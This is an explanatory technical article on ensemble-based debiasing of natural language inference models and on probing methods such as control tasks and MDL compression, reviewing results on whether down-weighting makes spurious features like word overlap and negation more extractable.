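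p_m(y | x) ∝ p(x_s | y, x_b)

This generally still depends on x_b, except when the dependence between x_s and x_b scales every label equally and so disappears in the rescaling. Negation in NLI clearly shows this dependence on x_b. The premise "A woman is sleeping" entails the hypothesis "A woman is sleeping" but contradicts "A woman is not sleeping". The two hypotheses differ only in "not", so the best main model must represent "not" to interpret the other words. The same is true of any other necessary spurious feature.

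An inaccurate bias-only model also forces the main model to represent the feature. Suppose the probability of contradiction given negation should be 0.8, but the bias-only model assigns 0.9. With no other evidence, the best main model then assigns contradiction 0.31 instead of 0.5 to cancel the excess, which requires it to detect negation.

In one of Clark and colleagues' synthetic tests, the main model learned to correct against a spurious feature. They put a token that indicated a label at the start of MultiNLI hypotheses, and a second token at the end that marked whether the first was reliable. In 80 percent of the examples, the first token matched the correct label 90 percent of the time, and in the rest it was random. The bias-only model saw only the first token. When the second token marked the first as random, the main model gave the indicated label an average probability of 22.5 percent,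 where an unbiased model would give 33 percent. The main model must have represented the first token, because it lowered the probability of whichever label that token indicated.

Product of experts assumes that the models' outputs are independent given the label. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) trains a small and a large model together and adds a constraint that pushes their outputs towards this independence. Without the constraint, evidence that both models use can count twice in the product.

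Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* that common bias-only models are poorly calibrated. When a calibrated model gives a label 80 percent probability, that label is correct about 80 percent of the time. They found that the bias-only model for word overlap is overconfident. They added a step that adjusts the bias-only model's probabilities, p_b, before the product is formed. In one version, they divide all the model's scores by a single number T, which changes its confidence but not its preferred label.

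### Debiased focal loss and two other variants

Debiased focal loss, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues introduced, uses the bias-only model to set a weight for each example:

−(1/N) Σ (1 − p_b(yᵢ))^γ log p_m(yᵢ)

γ controls how strongly the loss down-weights easy examples. Setting γ = 0 gives standard training, and γ = 1 gives the simple reweighting that Clark and colleagues used as a baseline. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ = 2 by default. With that setting, an example has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01 if the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and a weight of 0.95² ≈ 0.90 if that probability is 0.05.

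Confidence regularisation keeps every example but softens its target. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) first train a teacher in the standard way, with the same architecture as the main model. They raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β, where β is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, and rescale them to sum to 1. The main model learns to match these rescaled probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and two other labels 0.05 each. With β = 0.9, the targets become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the main model still learns which label is correct, but not to be confident about it. With β = 0.05, the correct label's target is 0.89.

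With a uniform main model and this teacher, the size of the gradient on the correct label's score is:

| Training method | p_b(y) = 0.9 | p_b(y) = 1/3 | p_b(y) = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Product of experts | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.007 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Confidence regularisation | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

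Only the product of experts gives an exception more influence than it has in standard training. Focal loss increases an exception's relative influence by reducing the influence of all other examples, and at γ = 2 the easy examples have almost none.

Focal loss also uses less of the bias-only model's output, because each example's weight depends only on the probability of the correct label. In another of Clark and colleagues' synthetic tests, the added token almost always stood for a wrong label, so it ruled out one of the three answers. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every example, so the weights were nearly equal. Reweighting with γ = 1 raised accuracy only from 68.1 to 70.4 percent, while the product of experts, which uses the whole distribution, reached 77.3 percent. Training on data with random tokens gave 78.9 percent.

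The earlier derivation carries over to focal loss, whose best main model is p_m ∝ p(y | x) (1 − p_b(y))^γ. Suppose an accurate bias-only model gives three equally common labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and x_s contains no evidence about the label. The best main model then gives the first label a probability of 0.33 under product of experts, 0.47 under focal loss with γ = 1, and 0.16 under focal loss with γ = 2. So even when the independence assumption holds, the best model under focal loss depends on the spurious feature, slightly favoring the label it predicts at γ = 1 and disfavoring that label at γ = 2. This might partly explain why Mendelson and Belinkov's probes could extract word overlap so easily from models trained with this loss.

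Learned-mixin, a variant from Clark and colleagues, lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each example:

p_c = softmax(log p_m + g(x) log p_b)

The factor g(x) is a learned, non-negative function of the main model's last hidden layer. In the test with the reliability token, g(x) was about 0 when the first token was random and 1.91 otherwise. The main model no longer had to cancel a bad prediction, and accuracy rose from 71.9 percent with the plain product to 75.8 percent. But since g(x) is computed from the hidden layer, that layer has to carry information about when the spurious feature is reliable. The main model can also set g(x) near 0 everywhere and learn the spurious feature itself. An added penalty discourages this, but Clark and colleagues chose its strength on the test set because they had no suitable validation set.

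### Gains on out-of-distribution tests

The largest set of comparable results comes from studies that train BERT on MultiNLI and test it on HANS. With standard training, these studies report HANS accuracy between 61 and 62.5 percent.

| Training method | Bias-only model | Study | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | Clark and colleagues | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| Reweighting, γ = 1 | overlap features | Clark and colleagues | 83.5% | 69.2% |
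| Product of experts | overlap features | Clark and colleagues | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| Learned-mixin | overlap features | Clark and colleagues | 84.3% | 64.0% |
| Product of experts, joint | overlap features | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.2% | 66.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, joint | overlap features | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.0% | 69.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | overlap features | Utama and colleagues | 84.3% | 69.1% |
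| Product of experts | tiny network | Sanh and colleagues | 81.4% | 68.8% |
| Product of experts | small subset | Utama and colleagues | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| Product of experts, calibrated | overlap features | Xiong and colleagues | 84.1% | 70.7% |
| Product of experts plus standard loss | yes-or-no classifiers | Jeon and colleagues | 82.7% | 72.6% |

Most methods gain 5 to 10 points on HANS, but scores vary by up to 3 or 4 points between runs of the same method, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little. The more informative result is that the tiny network and the small subset did about as well on HANS as features built specifically for word overlap, although they reduced MultiNLI accuracy more.

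In Sanh and colleagues' experiment, the product of experts raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in HANS from 26.7 to 56.4 percent but lowered it on the entailed pairs from 98.1 to 81.1 percent. Some of the gain on non-entailed pairs therefore came from answering "entailment" less often. Average accuracy across the two halves still rose, so the model also got better at telling the two kinds of pairs apart.

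Results on fact verification are similar. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a bias-only model that reads only the claim. On FEVER-Symmetric, they raised BERT's accuracy from 56.5 to 66.3 percent with the product of experts and to 64.0 percent with focal loss. Xiong and colleagues got 62.0 percent with a similar set-up and 65.9 percent after calibration.

Training a model to resist one spurious feature may not help it resist another. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT with a product of experts that targeted word overlap. HANS accuracy rose from 63.8 to 71.0 percent, but accuracy on examples that contradict the usual cues in the hypothesis fell from 73.9 to 70.1 percent. When they targeted sentence length instead, HANS accuracy fell to 59.5 percent.

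Combining bias-only models has given mixed results. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiplied the predictions of two, one for overlap and one for the hypothesis, into the main model's and kept most of the gain from each. When Liu and colleagues did this with three, HANS accuracy fell to 61.5 percent, below that of standard training. They reached 72.5 percent by training three separate models with reweighting and combining their predictions.

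### Costs on ordinary test data

Debiasing lowered accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI test examples by between zero and about four points. Some loss is expected because the spurious correlation also holds in the test data and helps there. Xiong and colleagues show that, with two labels, the ideal main model departs from the best prediction for the original data exactly when the bias-only model gives that prediction a higher probability than the full evidence does. If the full evidence gives contradiction 0.7 but negation alone gives it 0.8, the main model gives it only 0.37 and answers "entailment". Calibrating an overconfident bias-only model makes such reversals rarer. In their experiment, it raised MultiNLI accuracy from 82.8 to 84.1 percent and HANS accuracy from 68.1 to 70.7 percent, so part of the loss on MultiNLI was not necessary for robustness.

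Down-weighting also loses accuracy because it wastes data. A main model that learns little from the easy examples may end up bad at them. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues traced most of the product of experts' lost accuracy to these examples. Putting the bias-only model back into the product at test time restored the accuracy but also brought back the poor HANS score.

Down-weighting reduces accuracy on the full test set more when the main model is weaker. In an experiment by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, focal loss raised the accuracy of InferSent, a sentence encoder that predates BERT, from 68.9 to 73.1 percent on the SNLI hard set but cut it from 84.2 to 73.5 percent on the full test set. BERT lost only one point on the full test set.

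The loss of accuracy also grows with the strength of the correlation. In Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, word overlap alone is enough to classify almost 80 percent of the training examples correctly. Utama and colleagues tested BERT on PAWS, a set of question pairs with nearly the same words, most of which are not duplicates. The product of experts raised accuracy on the non-duplicates from 9.8 to 49.9 percent but lowered it on the duplicates from 96.9 to 71.0 percent. Accuracy on duplicates in the ordinary data also fell, from 88.4 to 80.8 percent. Confidence regularisation changed accuracy on PAWS less, to 19.8 percent on the non-duplicates and 91.0 percent on the duplicates.

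Two simple methods recover some of the lost MultiNLI accuracy. Sanh and colleagues added the standard loss to the product's loss, which raised MultiNLI accuracy from 81.4 to 83.3 percent but lowered accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs from 56.4 to 41.4 percent. Utama and colleagues gradually flattened the bias-only model's predictions during training, so that the easy examples regained some of their weight. With the small-subset model, this raised MultiNLI accuracy from 80.7 to 81.9 percent but lowered HANS accuracy from 68.5 to 66.8 percent.

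None of these adjustments helps if the data contain almost no exceptions to the spurious correlation. When Sanh and colleagues added an artificial token that nearly always predicted the label, the product of experts had few informative examples left to learn from, and its accuracy fell too.

### A 2026 test on SNLI

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reported almost no loss of accuracy from the method. The main model was ELECTRA-small, an encoder with 14 million parameters, and the bias-only model was the same encoder given only the hypothesis. Accuracy on SNLI was 89.3 percent with standard training and 89.1 percent with product of experts, while the share of examples on which the two models agreed fell from 49.9 to 45.0 percent.

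Mathew divides each example's loss by the bias-only model's confidence raised to the power 1.5, where confidence is the highest probability the model gives to any label, right or wrong. Despite the paper's title, this is not the product of experts described above. It gives less weight to an entailed pair with "nobody" in the hypothesis, because the bias-only model confidently labels the pair a contradiction. The product of experts emphasises such a pair, raising its gradient from 0.67 to 0.95.

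The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect model would agree with the bias-only model whenever the bias-only model is right, so the ideal level of agreement is the bias-only model's accuracy, not zero. Mathew gives that accuracy as 57.7 percent in some places and 45.8 percent in others. Only the lower figure is possible. If the bias-only model were right on 57.7 percent of examples, a main model that is wrong on 10.9 percent would have to agree with it on at least 46.8 percent, which is more than the reported agreement. The main model's agreement therefore fell to about the ideal level, but the bias-only model was much weaker than the hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018, which scored 67 to 69 percent on SNLI.

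Accuracy on 150 SNLI test examples that combine a negation word with high word overlap is more direct evidence about reliance. It rose from 78.9 to 82.7 percent, a difference of about six examples.

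## How probes measure what a representation encodes

To measure how well a representation encodes a spurious feature, researchers freeze the representation and train a linear probe to predict the feature from it. Test sets such as HANS instead measure how much the model relies on the feature.

### A probing experiment, step by step

Mendelson and Belinkov probed for word overlap in MultiNLI as follows:

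1. They fine-tuned BERT and then froze its weights, so that training the probe could not change the representation.
2. They labelled each premise-hypothesis pair by a fixed rule: 1 if every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, 0 otherwise. For negation, the rule was whether the hypothesis contains any of 27 negation words, including those ending in "n't".
3. They balanced the probing set by keeping every pair with full overlap and drawing an equal number at random from the rest, which gave 18,542 training pairs. Without this step, a probe could score well by always answering "no overlap".
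4. They ran the pairs through the frozen model and trained a linear probe on the resulting vectors. For a representation z, such a probe computes w · z + b and converts the result to a probability. It learns only the weights w and the constant b.
5. They measured the probe's accuracy on test pairs and repeated the experiment on two other encoders, BERT with random weights and BERT with pretraining but no fine-tuning.

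The probe was right on 59.7 percent of test pairs with the random encoder, 77.4 percent with the pretrained one and 88.8 percent with the fine-tuned one. Much of the information about overlap was therefore easy to extract before BERT had seen any NLI labels. The test sets are small, so differences of a point or two mean little. There are 464 pairs for overlap and 154 for a stricter version in which the hypothesis must be a subsequence of the premise.

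Balancing the probing set makes the two values of the feature equally common, but the feature still correlates with the task's label. McCoy and colleagues found that 89 percent of the full-overlap examples in MultiNLI are entailed, compared with roughly a third of the others. A model fine-tuned for NLI has to encode entailment, and a probe that detected only entailment could get about 78 percent of a balanced overlap set right. The probe on the fine-tuned model scored well above that, at 88.8 percent. Mendelson and Belinkov also saw the same trends when they probed the examples of each label separately, so the label probably does not explain their results.

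### Why accuracy can mislead

High accuracy can come from the probe instead of the representation. If a representation preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any property of the input from it, even if the encoder has done nothing to make that property easier to find.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorising its task. They probed ELMo, an encoder that predates BERT, for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The encoder can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

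| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer a linear probe. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Ranking two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

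*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks barely resemble natural language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so a probe does best by memorising a list of words and their tags. Random tags for words also don't carry over directly to a property of a whole sentence pair, such as overlap, so each kind of probe needs its own control. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than the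 controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they had detected more than position.

Accuracy also stops distinguishing between representations once it nears its ceiling. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) found that changing the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers. The layers scored 97.48 and 97.31 percent with one seed, and 97.38 and 97.48 percent with another. On ELMo's lowest layer, their probe predicted random tags more accurately (96.3 percent) than real ones (93.7 percent).

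### The online code and compression

Voita and Titov's solution was to measure how much data a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They treat probing as a communication problem in which a sender has the representations and their labels, and a receiver has only the representations. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The transmission is hypothetical, and only the number of bits matters.

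Sending a label without a probe takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels, so a yes-or-no feature takes 1 bit. If the sender and receiver have the same probe, a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. This is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9, 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1, so labels that the probe gets confidently wrong take many bits.

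The receiver does not start with a trained probe, and sending one would also cost bits. The online code solves this by having both sides train the same probe as the labels arrive:

1. The two sides agree on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed.
2. The sender transmits the first block of labels at log₂ K bits each.
3. Both sides train a probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next block.
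4. Both sides train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and continue until the last block.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, the total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1 percent of the data, and the total sent then roughly doubles at each step. Compression compares this with the cost of sending every label without a probe:

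compression = n log₂ K / L_online

In a hypothetical example, a researcher probes two representations, A and B, using 1,000 sentence pairs, each with a yes-or-no label for negation. Sending the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits.

| Labels sent | Examples the probe trained on | Cost with A | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits | 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits |
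| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.25 = 50 bits | 200 × 0.6 = 120 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 600 × 0.1 = 60 bits | 600 × 0.1 = 60 bits |
| Total | | 260 bits | 370 bits |
| Compression | | 3.8 | 2.7 |

The final probes are equally good, at 0.1 bits per label, so their accuracies would probably be about the same. Negation is still more extractable from A, because the probe needed fewer examples to learn it. Compression also depends on the probing set and the block sizes, so only scores from the same set-up are comparable. In this example, even a perfect probe could not score above 10, because the first block always takes 100 bits to encode.

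In Voita and Titov's experiments, code length was more reliable than accuracy. On ELMo's lowest layer, encoding the random tags took 302,000 bits and encoding the real ones took 173,000, although accuracy was higher on the random tags. When they repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, code length ranked the two tasks correctly in all ten, while accuracy ranked them wrongly in eight. A different code, which includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results.

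Mendelson and Belinkov report compression alongside accuracy for overlap in MultiNLI:

| Encoder | Probe accuracy | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 59.7% | 1.4 |
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuned in the standard way | 88.8% | 3.2 |

Their debiased models differ little in probe accuracy, which ranges from 90.9 to 93.6 percent, but their compression ranges from 3.6 to 4.9.

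The random encoder's score of 1.4 is surprisingly high, since guessing should give a score of 1. At best, a probe with 59.7 percent accuracy is certain of 19.4 percent of the labels and guesses the rest, getting half of those wrong. If its probabilities are reliable, it needs at least 0.81 bits per label, which limits compression to 1.24. A mismatch of units could explain the higher score. Many programs compute the loss with natural logarithms, which gives code lengths in nats, and dividing a uniform code length in bits by an online code length in nats would give 1/ln 2 = 1.44 for pure guessing. This would scale every score equally and leave the ranking of the models unchanged. Whatever the cause, the other models' scores are best compared with 1.4 rather than 1.

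### What extractability predicts

Extractability before fine-tuning helps predict which features a model will rely on afterwards. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied tasks with one target feature, which always determines the label, and one spurious feature, which usually occurs with it. They measured relative extractability as

MDL(spurious feature) / MDL(target feature)

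where MDL, the minimum description length, is the length of the online code. A ratio above 1 means that the target feature is easier to extract. They also varied the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature without the target. These are counterexamples, since a model that relies on the spurious feature gets them wrong.

They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors on the counterexamples once these made up 0.1 percent of its training data. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers are equal, the ratio was 0.001, and the network still relied on the spurious feature even when a large share of the training examples contradicted it.

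They then fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of target and spurious features. In one pair, the target feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, and changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious one. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples the model needed to become almost perfect. The rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, so models tended to need fewer counterexamples when the target feature was easier to extract. For some pairs with an easily extracted target, the models used it without any counterexamples.

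Lovering and colleagues point out that these results do not show that extractability causes reliance. They also computed MDL without freezing the model, so their measure reflects how easily fine-tuning can pick up a feature, not how easily a linear probe can extract it from a fixed representation. Mendelson and Belinkov measured extractability after fine-tuning, so these correlations do not apply to their scores.

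Reinforcement learning appears to follow a similar pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a target feature and negatively otherwise. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. Without counterexamples in training, the model earned more reward on prompts with only one of the two features when the target was relatively easy to extract. Harder targets needed more counterexamples before the model did well on prompts with only the spurious feature. Three tasks of increasing difficulty needed 1, 5 and 50 percent counterexamples, respectively.

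Prompts with only the target feature never appeared in training. More counterexamples improved results on these prompts in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks the model did not learn to use the target when it appeared alone. Cruz and colleagues left out runs that earned little reward on prompts with neither feature, so their results describe only runs where training worked reasonably well.

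Extractability is less useful for predicting performance in general. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 versions of a document retriever that differed only in their random seeds. The compression scores for gender and occupation correlated poorly with performance on most retrieval benchmarks, although the gender scores correlated strongly with performance on questions that require knowing someone's gender. The retrievers performed differently on questions about men and women, and this gap persisted when the researchers removed gender from the representations. The gap therefore probably came from the questions or the documents, even though gender was highly extractable.

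### What a probe cannot show

Models can encode features that are useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, selected the MultiNLI sentence pairs whose main verbs are both in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it cannot help a model predict the label. They trained some sentence encoders on these 69,652 pairs and others on an equally large sample of ordinary MultiNLI, then probed both groups for tense. In one architecture, probe accuracy was 82.8 percent for the encoder trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9 percent for the other.

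Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. With random word vectors, probe accuracy fell to about 63 percent for both encoders, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Ravichander and colleagues also trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" far better than chance, even though the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller representations encoded the "c" less. These encoders were simpler than BERT, and the probes had a hidden layer, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

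To find out whether a model uses encoded information, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this for a probe that detects true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B language model. It breaks the model's activations into simpler features and ranks them twice, first by how closely they match the probe and then by how strongly they affect the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of the model's answers, while removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the first flipped 6 percent.

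The layer where a probe detects a feature most easily may not be the layer where that feature affects the model's behaviour. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) probed a language model for the expertise of the person it was talking to. Expertise was easiest to detect at layer 8, but changing the activations there did not affect the model's behaviour. Effects appeared only near layer 36. The study covers one model and 28 base conversations.

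A probe may also detect something other than the intended feature. For example, a probe for negation could partly depend on how strongly a pair looks like a contradiction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes trained on balanced sets often reach high accuracy while depending heavily on correlated features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma) proves that a probe can depend on correlated features even when the intended feature alone would allow perfect accuracy.

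Experiments from 2026 on "feature strength" compared which features probes and fine-tuned classifiers prefer when two features are perfectly correlated. For example, the researchers trained both kinds of classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code to see whether they had learned the language or the type of text. They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and fitted a strength for each feature under each kind of classifier, so that the difference between two strengths predicts which feature the classifier prefers and by how much. For pairs left out of the fit, these predictions identified the preferred feature correctly 92.4 percent of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5 percent for linear probes. But the two sets of strengths agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Fine-tuned models were especially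 sensitive to short strings planted in the text, which barely change the average activation over a passage.

A simplified calculation suggests why the probes behave this way. Suppose switching one feature on moves the average representation by a vector a, and switching the other on moves it by b. If the two always occur together in training, the difference between the class averages is a + b, and a simple probe uses that as its direction. A test passage with only the first feature lies at (a − b)/2 from the midpoint of the two classes, so its score is

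(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the representation further. Fine-tuning can change the representation itself, so it need not follow the same rule.

These experiments mainly used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and AI agents did much of the work. The researchers think the overall story is about 80 percent likely to be correct. Averaging the activations over the whole passage also causes part of the disagreement. In three other models, probes on averaged activations had rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.71 with the fine-tuned strengths from Qwen3-1.7B. Probes on the final token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, had correlations of 0.86 to 0.89. Mendelson and Belinkov's probes are closer to the final-token kind, because they use the single vector that BERT passes to its classification layer.

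## What probes find in models trained by down-weighting

Mendelson and Belinkov found that down-weighting usually makes a spurious feature easier to extract from a model's representation, even though the model's predictions depend on it less. They re-implemented product of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularisation in a single codebase and used them to fine-tune BERT-base on MultiNLI, SNLI and FEVER. They probed the models for negation words, full word overlap, and hypotheses that are a subsequence of the premise, and averaged their results over five random seeds.

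They combined the methods with several bias-only models. Some received only hand-built overlap features, and some only the hypothesis or claim. Others were copies of BERT fine-tuned on 500 to 3,000 examples, or the much smaller TinyBERT. In some runs the bias-only model was trained jointly with the main model. Some combinations did not converge, leaving six to eight debiased models for each feature and dataset.

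### Word overlap in MultiNLI

In this table, HANS accuracy covers only the non-entailed pairs in the part of HANS that matches the feature.

| Training method | Bias-only model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | none | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Standard | none | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, joint | overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
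| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Product of experts, joint | TinyBERT | 4.2 | 73.1% | 4.3 | 27.2% |
| Focal loss, joint | overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Focal loss | small subset | 4.1 | 57.1% | 3.9 | 38.4% |
| Focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Focal loss, joint | TinyBERT | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |
| Confidence regularisation | small subset | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |

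All eight debiased models did better than the standard model on both parts of HANS and had higher compression for both features. Focal loss trained jointly with TinyBERT produced the largest change for subsequences, raising HANS accuracy from 6.5 to 57.6 percent and compression from 3.2 to 4.7.

These scores are easier to interpret as code lengths. Sending the labels of the 5,432 training pairs in the subsequence probing set takes 5,432 bits without a probe. With a probe, it takes about 2,860 bits for the pretrained encoder, 1,700 for the standard model and 1,160 for this debiased model. If the published scores mix bits and nats, as the random encoder's score suggests, the last two figures should be about 2,450 and 1,670, but their ratio stays the same. The final probes' accuracies differ less than the code lengths. They were 91.3 percent on the standard model and 95.1 percent on the debiased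 one, a difference of about six of the 154 test pairs.

Much of the rise happens without any debiasing. About two thirds of the bits saved between the pretrained encoder and this debiased model come from standard fine-tuning. The same calculation for the other features and datasets gives similar or higher shares, even though it always uses the debiased model with the highest compression:

| Feature and dataset | Pretrained | Standard | Debiased models | Share of saving due to standard fine-tuning |
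|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, MultiNLI | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.6–4.9 | 66% |
| Subsequence, MultiNLI | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.9–4.7 | 68% |
| Negation, MultiNLI | 1.57 | 2.42 | 2.60–2.85 | 78% |
| Overlap, SNLI | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.1–5.8 | 84% |
| Subsequence, SNLI | 2.2 | 5.4 | 4.4–6.7 | 88% |
| Negation, SNLI | 2.01 | 3.48 | 4.41–5.24 | 69% |
| Negation, FEVER | 1.64 | 2.97 | 3.00–3.31 | 89% |

For negation in MultiNLI, the probe was 52.8 percent accurate on the pretrained encoder, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy was 85.2 percent after standard fine-tuning and between 86.1 and 88.4 percent after debiasing. Learning the task apparently adds information about negation to the vector passed to the classification layer, and debiasing adds a little more.

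### Smaller effects and exceptions

Debiasing had a small effect on compression on FEVER. Four of the seven debiased models had compression within one standard deviation of the standard model's 2.97. Focal loss with TinyBERT had the highest compression, 3.31, and the highest accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric, 62.2 percent compared with 56.0 percent for the standard model.

In MultiNLI, compression for negation rose even where robustness did not. On a MultiNLI hard set, built like the SNLI one, the standard model scored 76.7 percent and the debiased models scored between 75.6 and 77.8 percent. The model trained with confidence regularisation had the highest compression and scored 76.6 percent. Successful debiasing therefore doesn't explain why negation became more extractable in that model.

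On SNLI, two methods left overlap slightly less extractable than standard training did. Compression was 4.2 for confidence regularisation with a small-subset bias-only model and 4.1 for focal loss with TinyBERT, compared with 4.6 for the standard model. Both models also had lower compression for subsequences. They were more robust, scoring 62.0 and 55.7 percent on the overlap part of HANS, compared with 48.4 percent for the standard model. The drops in compression are about as large as the standard deviations between runs, so they are weak evidence that either method removes the feature. On MultiNLI, however, focal loss with TinyBERT had one of the highest compression scores.

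Across all features and datasets, 46 of the 50 results for debiased models show higher compression than standard training, and all 50 show higher compression than the pretrained encoder.

### Stronger debiasing and unrelated properties

Comparing different methods leaves many things uncontrolled, so Mendelson and Belinkov also varied the strength of a single method. They trained models on MultiNLI using focal loss with γ set to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Compression for overlap and subsequences increased with γ.

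This is better evidence of a causal effect than a comparison across methods, but a larger γ may lead models to use the spurious feature in reverse rather than ignore it. In the earlier example with bias-only probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a model that ignored the feature would give the first label a probability of 0.33. The best main model under focal loss gives it 0.16 at γ = 2, 0.04 at γ = 3 and 0.01 at γ = 4. It must detect the feature to push the probability that low, so some of the increase in extractability may come from this reversed use.

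Confidence regularisation makes the training targets less confident for examples that the bias-only model gets right. To match these targets, the main model has to distinguish those examples from the others, and the easiest way to do so may be to detect the spurious feature.

Debiased models might also just retain more information of every kind. To check this, Mendelson and Belinkov probed the MultiNLI models for nine linguistic properties, including verb tense, sentence length and whether the subject is singular or plural. Standard fine-tuning had made most of these harder to extract. Compression for tense, for example, fell from 3.05 in the pretrained encoder to 2.38, while the debiased models averaged 2.52.

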